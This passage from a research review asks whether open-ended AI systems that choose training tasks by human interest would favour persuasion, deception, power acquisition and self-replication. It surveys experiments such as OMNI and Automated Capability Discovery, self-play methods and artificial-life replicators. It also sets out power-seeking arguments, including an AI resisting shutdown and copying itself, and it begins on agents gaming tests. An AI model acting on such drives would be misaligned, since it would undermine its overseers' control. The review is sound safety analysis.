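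The case that people find these capabilities interesting is strongest for persuasion. Schools run debating clubs, companies pay for sales training, and Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* (1936) still sells. People clearly consider persuasion worth learning, whether or not they find it gripping. Much of this interest has nothing to do with harm, since doctors need to persuade patients and teachers need to persuade pupils. But the argument requires only that persuasion tasks pass a filter for human interest unusually often and that the resulting skill also works for harmful ends.

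Games about gaining power are also common, from Monopoly and Risk to the *Civilization* series of computer games, and people study management, investing and politics partly to gain money or influence. But the category has no clear boundary. Almost any game with a score involves gathering some resource, and an agent in Crafter gathers wood and iron. If that counts, most ordinary tasks become "dangerous" and comparing the two groups becomes meaningless. A narrower definition that includes only control over other people or unauthorised access to computers makes the evidence from games weaker, because conquering territory in a board game has little in common with getting an administrator's password.

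There is far less evidence that people find self-replication interesting. Programmers write quines, programs whose only output is their own source code, as a puzzle. Enthusiasts of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, have designed patterns that build copies of themselves. Both are examples of people practising self-replication out of interest, but they come from small communities. Most people know the idea from science fiction, as a threat, and would probably rather learn a skill like playing the guitar than how to copy a program to another computer. A language model could well rate self-replication as more interesting than the general public does, since programmers write a disproportionate share of the text on the internet.

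The evidence for the first premise suggests that people find some dangerous tasks interesting, but there is no figure for the proportion they find interesting, or for the same proportion among the ordinary tasks that compete with them. The selection ratio depends on both figures. None of the transmission experiments asked people how worthwhile it would be to learn a set of dangerous and ordinary tasks, and the popularity of a few games can't replace that comparison.

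### Content biases in language models

If people prefer to retell threats and gossip, their writing will contain a lot of both, and a model trained on it may reproduce the preference. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested this with stories from five earlier studies of people. They asked ChatGPT to shorten each story, omitting information if necessary, and then to shorten its own summary in the same way, for three steps in all. They preregistered their hypotheses and repeated each chain five times.

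The table lists their main results. The effect is a coefficient from a statistical model of the proportion of content retained, so 0.117 can be read as an advantage of about 12 percentage points.

| Content ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related statements | Other negative and neutral statements | 0.523 |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 0.321 |
| Negative readings of ambiguous events | Positive or still ambiguous readings | 0.183 |
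| Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
| Negative statements that pose no threat | Neutral statements | 0.070 |

In the story with ambiguous events, a girl sees a man "taking" an old woman's bag, which could mean he is helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT's summaries mostly made details like this one negative, as people's retellings had. Participants in the original study of social information retained gossip, such as a student's affair with a professor, about as well as other social information, but ChatGPT retained noticeably more of the gossip. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that it may have a stronger preference for emotional social content than people do.

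Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the bias can appear without a long chain of summaries. This matters for task selection, where a filter often judges a task only once. But usefulness could also explain the largest effect, which was for threats. The statements were about products that a friend was thinking of buying, and a warning about sprained ankles is more useful to a buyer than a remark about smelly fabric. A model that kept whatever was most useful would have produced much the same result as one biased toward threats.

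These experiments used a single prompt and the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Later studies changed the texts and instructions as well as the models, so they test the same idea but are not direct replications.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using six language models and three instructions: to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They looked for attractors, states toward which texts drift wherever they start. To find them, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the initial one:

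final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I / (1 − s), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, a classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1. Suppose I is 0.01 and s is 0.1 for this property. A text that starts at 0.8 would end the first chain at 0.09 and the second at about 0.02, then approach 0.011 over further chains. In the real chains, toxicity scores quickly fell and clustered tightly near zero, and toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties Perez and colleagues measured.

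A falling toxicity score doesn't rule out a taste for harmful content, because the classifier measured only rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. A polite scam letter would score close to zero. The idea of an attractor is more useful to the argument than the toxicity result. In the earlier example of compounding, the dangerous share kept climbing. But if a language model also rewrites the tasks, as in OMNI-EPIC, its own tendencies may pull them toward a fixed level of danger, higher or lower than where they began. One round of output would then be a poor guide to the long run. In one condition that Perez and colleagues tested, the less toxic of two models after the first step was the more toxic after nine.

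Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, asked a much newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to pass on the important parts of a message to another AI agent, 100 times in a row. In one experiment, the messages were social media posts about a job change, written with different degrees of emotion. Another language model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. On average, the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending below a post that had started out mild.

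In a further experiment, each post started with one dominant emotion. After 100 steps, 96 per cent of the anxious posts and 94 per cent of the angry ones had kept that emotion, but only 4 per cent of the disgusted ones had. Most of the disgusted posts had become hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked the model to rewrite the final message for a human reader. This single step reduced the share of posts that kept their original emotion to 27 per cent for anxious posts and 59 per cent for angry ones. Hope was again the most common replacement.

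This result limits how far the 2023 findings apply to current models, but doesn't overturn them. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the emotional tone of a message, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events were kept in summaries. A summary can report a theft in a calm tone. The events matter more than the tone for a task filter, because a fraud task still trains a system to commit fraud when it is described blandly.

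Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments is closer to a task filter because it made pieces of content compete. A text on zoning or campus speech contained four arguments, two of which earlier research with people suggested were strong and two weak. After 100 steps, the strong arguments kept 25 per cent of their key points on average and the weak ones 14 per cent. When each argument was passed along alone, the gap was small for zoning and absent for campus speech. The model's selections therefore matched human preferences most clearly when it had to choose between alternatives, as OMNI's language model does when it chooses from a list of tasks. However, keeping more of the persuasive arguments doesn't show that the model would prefer persuasion as a task.

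### How closely models match human judgements of interest

Retelling is an indirect test of interest. A few studies have asked models and people the same question about what is interesting, mostly in mathematics and science. Interest in these fields is close to the second meaning, that a problem, idea or theorem deserves someone's time.

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics through an online platform. Each person rated how interesting ten contest problems were on a scale from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The full set contained 18 problems, one of which, 28 + 13, was deliberately dull. Twelve language models rated the same problems. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and the human averages, which measures their shared variation, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Between two randomly chosen halves of the human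 group, it was 0.72. The best models predicted average human interest about as well as one group of people predicts another, although 18 problems are a small sample.

The models matched the spread of human ratings less closely than they matched the averages. Mishra and colleagues calculated how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human ones. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. It was 12.4 for the closest model, Mistral 7B Instruct, and more than 21 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. Combining several models reduced the distance to about 9.

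A model that matches people's average rating but not the spread of their ratings could be a cruder filter than the people it imitates. Suppose half of a group rates a game about running confidence tricks at 90 and the other half at 20, so the average is 55. If the model always answers 55 and the filter accepts every task rated above 50, the game always passes, although half the people would have rejected it. If the average were slightly under 50, a model that always gave the average would always reject the game, even if many people liked it.

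The models also seemed to base their ratings on different reasons, since their rationales correlated only weakly with those that people selected. The squared correlation between ratings of interest and difficulty was 0.47 for the average person but 0.9 or more for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A filter built on such a model might promote a task simply because it is hard, whether it is an elaborate fraud or an engineering problem. If models and people agree for different reasons, their agreement is also less likely to carry over from contest problems to unfamiliar tasks.

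In a larger comparison, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) used a network of concepts from 58 million papers to generate personalised research ideas. More than 100 research group leaders, from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated over 4,400 of these ideas for interest. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the ratings with an AUROC of about 0.67. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen interesting idea above a randomly chosen uninteresting one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the ratings did no better overall, at 0.64, though it was more precise about its top-ranked ideas.

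An AUROC of 0.67 is a weak match, which dilutes any human bias if the model's errors are unrelated to danger. In the earlier invented example, people find 60 per cent of dangerous tasks and 20 per cent of ordinary ones interesting, which gives a selection ratio of about 3. A language model that gives yes-or-no answers in their place, and is wrong for a third of the tasks in each group, has an AUROC of 0.67. It accepts 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.33, or about 53 per cent, of the dangerous tasks and 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.33, or about 40 per cent, of the ordinary ones, so the selection ratio falls to about 1.3. If the model instead tends to overrate dangerous tasks, as ChatGPT overrated gossip, the ratio could stay at 3 or rise above it.

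The ratings people give a researcher may also differ from the choices they make in their own work. *What makes a theorem interesting?* uses those choices instead. Mathematicians who contribute to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, mark some theorems in each file as main results. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, saw only the theorems' statements and rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each one. It ranked a main result above another theorem from the same branch of mathematics in 76 per cent of pairs. The figure was 81 per cent for theorems on curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems.

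The study also tested the model on results that authors chose to state in their introductions. It scored 67 per cent on papers from 2010 to 2018 and slightly higher on papers posted after its release, so its success didn't come only from memorised famous papers. It was much less reliable with close variants of a theorem. After trivial variants were removed, in 45 per cent of cases it picked the version that mathematicians had kept, compared with 26 per cent for a random choice. An open-ended system that produces many variants of a task would need to distinguish between close variants like these.

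On curated lists, the model's advantage over a simpler statistical method came from information about which results people teach, survey and list as landmarks. If a task filter relies on similar information, it could favour tasks that are prominent in human culture, as bluffing and conquest certainly are. But the things people teach differ from the things they tell stories about, and a filter for what is worth learning ought to rely more on what people teach.

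None of these studies included a dangerous task. They show that models can absorb a good part of a community's taste, which supports the second premise in general terms, but they can't show whether models share people's taste for deception or power. Criteria from mathematics may not apply to deception or power. *What makes a theorem interesting?* summarises a 2026 survey in which Quaresma and Graziani asked experts what makes geometric theorems interesting. They report six qualities: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Danger is not on the list, as one would expect in a survey about geometry, but a clever fraud could still score well on surprise, and even on usefulness to the person committing it.

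### Safety training and the wording of the prompt

Developers train most commercial language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training may make them reluctant to propose or approve dangerous tasks. If the reluctance is strong enough, an interest filter would steer the agent away from danger. Let q be the fraction of dangerous tasks that the model would otherwise call interesting but rejects because of its safety training. With the weights of boring tasks left out, the selection ratio is

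R = d(1 − q) / o

where d and o are again the fractions of dangerous and ordinary tasks that the model would call interesting without safety training. R falls below 1 when q is greater than 1 − o/d. In the example with 60 and 20 per cent, safety training must block more than two thirds of those dangerous tasks to reverse the bias. With the diluted figures of 53 and 40 per cent, blocking about a quarter is enough.

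Whether real models reach these levels depends mostly on how harmful the dangerous tasks look. Of the 100 dangerous tasks in the example, suppose 10 are openly harmful, such as stealing a password, and 90 look harmless, such as bluffing at cards. A model that rejects all 10 and likes 60 per cent of the rest accepts 54, so the selection ratio drops only from 3 to 2.7. Similarly, Acerbi and Stubbersfield note that OpenAI trained later models to avoid harmful output, but that hardly anyone would class the biases they measured as harmful, apart from gender stereotypes. They therefore think these biases plausibly survived the training.

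Direct evidence on safety training is mixed. Perez and colleagues compared two models with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. This training appeared to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity, but did not clearly change where the texts ended up. They suggest this may be because developers had already removed much toxic text from the original training data. Ghafouri and Ferrara attribute the shift toward hope in messages for human readers to training for helpfulness. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no version of the model without that training for comparison. Neither study involved choosing tasks. A developer can also avoid the reluctance by using a base model as the judge.

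The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the training. In the experiments by Perez and colleagues, texts drifted more strongly toward the model's preferred state when the instruction was looser. "Continue" had the strongest effect, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". If task selection works similarly, a model's own leanings would influence its choice most when the prompt only asks for something interesting, and less when it lists criteria. Ghafouri and Ferrara's final step shows how sensitive the result can be to the instruction, since the model turned most anxious messages into something else once the instruction mentioned a human reader.

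Asking for "worthwhile" or "useful" tasks moves the judgement from the first meaning of interest to the second, which should remove some of the advantage that deception gets from making good stories. It would probably do little about persuasion, which people learn because it is useful, or about gaining resources, which helps with nearly any goal. For self-replication, the effect depends on whom the task should be useful to. An engineer who runs large computer systems has good reasons to want software that can start new copies of itself, but most other people don't. Asking for usefulness also has little effect where a task can qualify on other grounds, as in OMNI-EPIC's later check.

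## What tasks interest-guided systems have chosen so far

The third premise of the argument is that an interest filter gives dangerous tasks more training than they would otherwise get. We can test this by looking at which tasks such systems have chosen. Almost none of the published examples are alarming, but in most of the experiments the system had no dangerous task to choose. The main exception is a 2025 project in which one language model invented thousands of text tasks to probe another.

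### Kitchens, robots and Minecraft

In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 both suggested the tasks and judged which were interesting. The agent had 13 actions, which let it move, turn, look up and down, pick up, put down, open, close, slice and fill objects, and switch appliances on and off. Each task had to be a sequence of object states, such as an apple being held and then not held, because the program checked those states to see whether the agent had succeeded. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested that it learn to slice the potato, pick up the knife and find the coffee machine.

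OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks, meaning it succeeded at each more than 60 per cent of the time, while agents trained with the two rival methods learned 2 and 0. The rival methods' random tasks included breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. None of the four capabilities could appear in either set of tasks, because changing the state of kitchen objects can't amount to deceiving or persuading anyone. The experiment compares training with and without a filter, but it can't yield a selection ratio because there were no dangerous tasks to compare with the ordinary ones.

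OMNI's other two worlds were just as limited. Crafter normally includes enemies, but OMNI's version removed them along with the survival part of the game. In BabyAI, the agent could go to objects, pick them up, put them next to each other and open doors. Some doors were locked, and opening one is the nearest thing in these experiments to gaining access, but nobody owned the rooms or anything in them.

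OMNI-EPIC had more freedom to invent tasks because Claude 3 Opus wrote the code for each world, and GPT-4o later judged whether the tasks were interesting. However, the robot could only move, turn and jump. Faldor and colleagues illustrate the method with a bridge whose segments move and a ball that the robot must kick into a moving target. The generated code can make objects move on their own, so a language model could in principle write a task that rewards the robot for slipping past a patrolling guard. The robot would mostly learn timing. Its behavior would look like deception, but a scripted guard has no beliefs to mislead.

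Faldor and colleagues group Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, with OMNI as a system in which a foundation model proposes tasks that are both learnable and interesting. They criticise both for confining the agent to a predefined range of conditions. Minecraft still offers more scope than a kitchen, because players gather resources and make weapons, and on shared servers they can trade with, trick or rob one another. An agent that plays alone can still accumulate resources. Under the broadest definition, that counts as acquiring power, but so does most ordinary play.

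Where dangerous tasks are impossible, their absence is no evidence about the filter. Even where they are possible, a short record is weak evidence. The one training run that OMNI-EPIC describes in detail covered 22 tasks that the robot learned or failed. If, for illustration, the robot's world had allowed dangerous tasks and 1 per cent of the available tasks had been dangerous, the chance of 22 harmless tasks in a row would be 80 per cent with a selection ratio of 1 and 52 per cent with a ratio of 3. Someone who had thought the two ratios equally likely would still give the higher one a 39 per cent chance after seeing the clean record.

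### Automated Capability Discovery

A better test needs a larger record and a world in which dangerous tasks can occur. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) comes closest to providing both. Its system uses one language model, the "scientist", to invent tasks that reveal what another, the "subject", can and can't do. The two can be the same model. Clune also worked on OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, and the new system borrows their method of growing an archive of tasks by adding only interesting ones.

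Each round, or generation, runs as follows:

1. The system shows the scientist a sample of tasks from the archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. The scientist writes a new "task family" as a Python program, with two versions of the task, instructions for the subject and a method of scoring. The score comes from a simple check in code or, for tasks without a single right answer, from GPT-4o acting as judge.
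3. The scientist revises the program, up to five times, after seeing how the subject performs on it.
4. GPT-4o compares the task family with its five nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If not, the system discards it.
5. The subject attempts the surviving tasks several times, and the system files the results as capabilities or failures.

The tasks were text puzzles and writing exercises that the subject answered in one turn. This rules out deception sustained over several turns, but many dangerous topics were still possible. The scientist could have asked for a sales pitch, a letter from a fraudster or a program that prints its own source code. The prompt for writing tasks forbids downloading data and opening files, but places no limit on topics. It includes a request for tasks that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures.

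Lu and colleagues ran the system three times, for 5,000 generations each. They then grouped similar tasks with a clustering algorithm and had GPT-4o label each cluster in up to ten words. The table shows how many tasks fell into clusters whose labels mention persuasion or cryptography. No other published label refers to persuasion, deception or security.

| Scientist and subject | Tasks kept | Clusters | Tasks under a persuasion label | Tasks under a cryptography label |
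|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on itself | 1,330 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o on Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 | 61 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 0 | 55 |

The 61 persuasion tasks are in a cluster called "Ethical, Logical, and Persuasive Argumentation", which makes up 4.4 per cent of its run. The 55 cryptography tasks come from two clusters about designing and analysing ciphers, a skill used at least as often to protect secrets as to expose them. None of the 98 labels mentions deception, self-replication or gaining power. The largest clusters with a clear theme concern puzzles, music, storytelling, scientific reasoning and, for Claude, combinations of AI with biology and linguistics.

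These figures are a poor substitute for a count of individual tasks, because the persuasion cluster also contains ethical and logical arguments that may not persuade anyone, and persuasive tasks may sit in other clusters. When GPT-4o tested itself, 191 tasks (14 per cent) fell into clusters on argumentation, legal drafting, dialogue and strategic planning, which are likely to include persuasion and perhaps some deception. The corresponding clusters in the Llama run hold 215 tasks (15 per cent). Most of these tasks are probably as harmless as drafting a contract or comforting a friend. The share of tasks that train persuasion or deception could therefore be close to zero or above 10 per cent.

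The clustering could also have hidden a small group of dangerous tasks, since Lu and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at 16. If 1 per cent of the 1,330 tasks that GPT-4o kept for itself had been about deception, those 13 tasks would have been too few to form their own cluster. With a selection ratio of 3, there would have been about 39, enough to form a cluster, but only if they resembled each other more than they resembled the puzzles, stories and legal problems around them. The absence of a deception label is therefore some evidence against a very large bias, but little evidence against a moderate one.

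### The effect of the model that proposes the tasks

Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the filter in all three runs so that they could compare scientists fairly, but replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the scientist still changed the tasks a great deal. Nine of Claude's 46 clusters have "quantum" in their labels, in combinations such as quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. These nine clusters contain 633 tasks, or 22 per cent of the run. Neither run with GPT-4o as the scientist produced a cluster with that word in its label. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's training, which was meant to give it a more creative personality.

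Quantum-inspired storytelling is unlikely to harm anyone, but the result shows that a model's preference for one theme can fill a large part of an archive. A novelty filter may do little to stop this, because GPT-4o accepted hundreds of tasks with the same theme as long as each applied it to something else. If a scientist model preferred trickery, its tasks about card tricks, forged letters and false alibis could presumably pass the same filter. Claude apparently had no such preference, or none strong enough to show up in the labels.

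Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between scientist models. When Lu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o run with three random seeds, for 500 generations each, the tasks covered similar topics every time. Changing the subject model had a smaller effect than changing the scientist model. With Llama 3 8B as the subject, GPT-4o still proposed mostly puzzles, stories, code and music, although this was the run that produced the persuasion cluster.

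It isn't clear how much of this reflects human interest. The filter's prompt lists the novelty of the subject area, the difficulty, the capability under test and whether the subject succeeded as factors to consider, but not whether people would find the task interesting or worthwhile. Lu and colleagues also tried to have the model predict which tasks people would find surprising, but its predictions often differed from their own views and sometimes included trivial successes. People recruited online marked about 37 per cent of the tasks as surprising, which was too many for their ratings to be useful as a filter, so the researchers chose the surprising examples by hand. Surprise is only one part of interest, but these results are a reason not to treat the archive as a record of human taste.

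### From a chosen task to training

Automated Capability Discovery tests the subject model without training it, so a task about persuasion would reveal an ability the model already had. Lu and colleagues regard this as a safety benefit. For example, if the system found a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer could fix the problem before release.

The success rates give a rough idea of what would happen if a developer did train on these tasks. Llama 3 8B succeeded at 93 per cent of the tasks in the persuasion cluster but only 28 per cent in the main puzzle cluster. GPT-4o succeeded at 90 per cent of the argumentation tasks and all of the dialogue tasks, compared with 55 per cent for advanced mathematics. A system that also followed learning progress, as OMNI does, would soon have little left to learn from argumentation and dialogue, so it would train mostly on puzzles and mathematics.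 Persuasion would then make up a smaller share of the training than of the archive.

That conclusion depends heavily on how the system measures success. GPT-4o judged whether answers to open-ended tasks met the instructions, so a model could pass a persuasion task without changing anyone's mind. Human reviewers mostly agreed with these automated scores, which were slightly lenient toward the model being tested. If a developer instead scored persuasion by how many people the model persuaded, the model could keep improving for much longer, and a system that chooses tasks by learning progress would keep giving it more persuasion practice.

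A system can also choose dangerous subjects to study without training on them. The AI Scientist (2024), by Clune, Cong Lu and others, proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes a paper about the results. Its range of possible topics is much wider than kitchen tasks, since persuasion and self-copying software are both legitimate research subjects. But writing a paper on persuasion doesn't necessarily make the system more persuasive. The danger would come from how someone used the paper, including to train another model.

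### Models that write their own training tasks

Lu and colleagues suggest that models could one day improve themselves by learning from tasks like the ones their system invents. In 2026, several groups published versions of this idea, called self-play, in which a language model trains on tasks that it or a partner model writes.

Early self-play for language models concentrated on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) extended it to tasks with no single right answer. The same model writes a task, an answer and a rubric for marking answers, and then trains on the marks. The method improved the small language model Qwen-2.5-7B at long answers to healthcare questions, creative writing and following instructions. None of these skills is dangerous in itself, but the method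 removes one obstacle to training dangerous ones. A system that writes its own rubrics could practise persuasive writing, which is hard to practise when a computer must check the answers because it has no answer key.

In *SCOPE* (2026), a "Challenger" writes tasks based on a collection of documents, and a "Solver" trains on them. The paper warns that the Challenger may produce harmful tasks, such as writing medical misinformation, and that the harm could spread from one round of training to the next. The system's quality checks reject only tasks that are badly formed or unrelated to the source documents, so they don't screen for harm. The paper recommends that future versions add a safety filter and watch for a drift toward harmful topics. The warning is about a possible risk and doesn't cover how often the Challenger wrote such tasks.

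Writing medical misinformation would count as training in deception under the broad definition, so *SCOPE* shows that such tasks are realistic once a model can write its own exercises in prose. But it doesn't support the claim about human interest, because the checks it describes don't select for interest. The paper attributes one kind of harmful task, the repetition of stereotypes, to stereotypes in the source documents.

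*Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains both the model that proposes tasks and the model that solves them. Each proposal must include a task description and a list of subtasks without repeats, and it may mention only applications or objects that the proposer has encountered. None of these requirements concerns whether a task is interesting or harmful. During training, the share of proposals that met the requirements rose from about 45 per cent to about 80 per cent.

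The same thing could happen with an interest filter. In OMNI-EPIC the task generator is a fixed language model, so the filter can only accept or reject its proposals. A generator that learned from the filter's decisions would propose more and more of the kinds of tasks the filter accepts. If the filter slightly favored deceptive tasks, their share of proposals could grow from round to round, even without variants of old tasks building on one another. Zhang and colleagues expected a model of interestingness to develop faults in this situation. *Explorer-Zero* demonstrates the general mechanism with harmless rules, but nobody appears to have tried it with an interest filter.

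Training on harmless tasks can also have harmful effects. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that self-play often leaves the model's intermediate reasoning unsupervised. A model could reach good answers through unsafe reasoning, and further training might reinforce that reasoning. Counting dangerous tasks would not reveal this problem, because the tasks could all be ordinary mathematics.

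### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have varied an interest filter and counted the dangerous tasks that resulted. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC compared runs that chose tasks by interest with runs that did not, but they measured how many tasks the agent learned or how diverse the tasks were, in worlds where dangerous tasks could hardly arise. Automated Capability Discovery allowed a wider range of tasks but never changed the filter.

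Much of the material for such a study already exists. Lu and colleagues have published their code, their logs and all the tasks they discovered, and the program has a setting for changing the model used as the filter. The run in which GPT-4o tested itself cost about $450. Researchers could read the 5,598 tasks from the three runs and count those that involve any of the four capabilities, instead of guessing from cluster labels.

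That count would give only the share of accepted tasks that are dangerous. To find the selection ratio, researchers would also need the share among all proposals, including rejected ones. If 3 per cent of accepted tasks and 1 per cent of all proposals involved deception, the ratio would be 3. If both figures were 3 per cent, the ratio would be 1. The deceptive tasks would then come from the scientist model, and changing the filter's criteria for interest would not remove their cause.

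## Whether the same capabilities appear without a filter for human interest

According to the argument, selecting tasks by human interest adds danger. No direct test of interest filters exists, so the closest comparison is with systems that select by survival, control over the environment, test scores or difficulty. If a capability also appears in those systems, human interest isn't needed to explain it, although an interest filter could still make it more common or make it appear sooner. The answer differs a good deal among the four capabilities.

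### Self-replication

Self-copying programs can evolve in a system where nobody judges what is interesting. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of short programs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that Ray began with a self-copying program, whose descendants mutated and competed for processor time and memory. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the only goals in such a system are to survive and replicate. Parasites that exploited other programs' copying code soon evolved, and hyperparasites evolved in response.

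Tierra shows that copying persists and diversifies once it exists, but not how it begins, because Ray wrote the first replicator by hand. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without one. Each of their main runs began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. They used a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the system picked random pairs of programs, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it in two. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, so both halves could change. The system did not score programs for copying or anything else.

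Self-replicators took over the population within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers removed all random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, the figure was about 50 per cent. Replicators were rarely present from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs. Even when the researchers planted a working replicator by hand, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 per cent of runs, partly because a neighbouring program could destroy it first.

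Whether replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a variant of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and they suspect that this length kept replicators from appearing.

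These experiments detected replicators only when they had taken over. Several of the same researchers later built a test for individual replicators. It runs a program against random neighbours for five generations and checks whether most of its bytes survive in place. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used this test in *BFF* to compare the interacting population with plain random search.

| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
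|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further useful byte made more common | 94,000 |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly through interaction and self-modification. The newer result weakens that conclusion, because random search finds replicators faster once someone has chosen a suitable mix of bytes. Interaction still matters for whether replicators take over after they appear. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from building longer copied strings step by step, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

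Self-replication can arise without a filter for human interest where a short program can copy itself and the copies stay in the population. Current AI agents are much harder to copy, because a language model runs to many gigabytes and needs suitable hardware. A random search would be no more likely to find a way to copy one than it was to find a self-copying program in SUBLEQ. The agents in OMNI and OMNI-EPIC also gain nothing by copying themselves, since the surrounding program selects what to keep. Evolutionary pressure toward copying would appear only if a developer let agents launch further agents and kept whichever were still running.

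### Acquisition of power

The best-known reason to expect AI systems to acquire power is that power helps with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and gather resources. It needn't value these things for themselves, since it can't win games while switched off, and more computing power lets it search more moves. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls such aims instrumentally convergent, meaning that agents with very different final goals would share them as intermediate steps.

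Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave part of this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

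POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward at s because the agent receives it whatever it does next.

A small example shows why an optimal agent tends to seek power defined this way. An agent can go left to a single room or right to a hallway that leads to three rooms, and it can stay for good in any room it enters. It cares only about its long-run average reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the best room is off the hallway, so going right is optimal. This is true although none of the reward functions includes a reward for keeping options open. If the single room represents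 being switched off, staying on is optimal under most reward functions.

The theorem generalises this kind of counting. If the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the side with more options. The proof assumes a finite environment with the right symmetries and an optimal agent, whereas real training produces imperfect agents. It also counts all rearrangements equally, although developers pick rewards for a purpose. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result beyond optimal agents to decision procedures that someone can redirect toward many different goals. Neither result shows that a particular trained system will seek power.

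If access and resources help with most tasks, an agent that trains on a wide range of tasks will practise acquiring them, however the tasks were chosen. In Crafter, for example, making an iron pickaxe requires the same materials whether the task was chosen by a language model, by learning progress or at random.

Some agents seek influence even more directly because their reward measures it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. In its usual form, the empowerment of a state s is

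𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state after those actions, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the resulting state. The maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing A. If the environment has no randomness, the maximum equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps.

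A robot on a grid that can stay put or move one square in four directions can reach five squares in one step from the middle of a room, so its empowerment there is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three squares, which gives about 1.6 bits, and in a locked cell one square wide it has zero. A robot that maximises empowerment moves away from corners and, if it looks far enough ahead, learns to open doors. If people in its world did what it asked, it could bring about a wider range of futures, so persuading them would also raise its empowerment.

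Empowerment selects for power without any filter for human interest. Adding such a filter would probably make the selection for power weaker, since people find many activities worthwhile, such as playing the violin, that give nobody any control.

### Deception and the gaming of tests

The clearest evidence of misleading output without an interest filter comes from a system that selects by test scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own software. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both this system and OMNI, but this one has no model of interestingness. It keeps an archive of agents and is more likely to pick parents that have higher test scores and fewer offspring. The parent analyzes its test logs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The system keeps the resulting agent if it runs and can still edit code.

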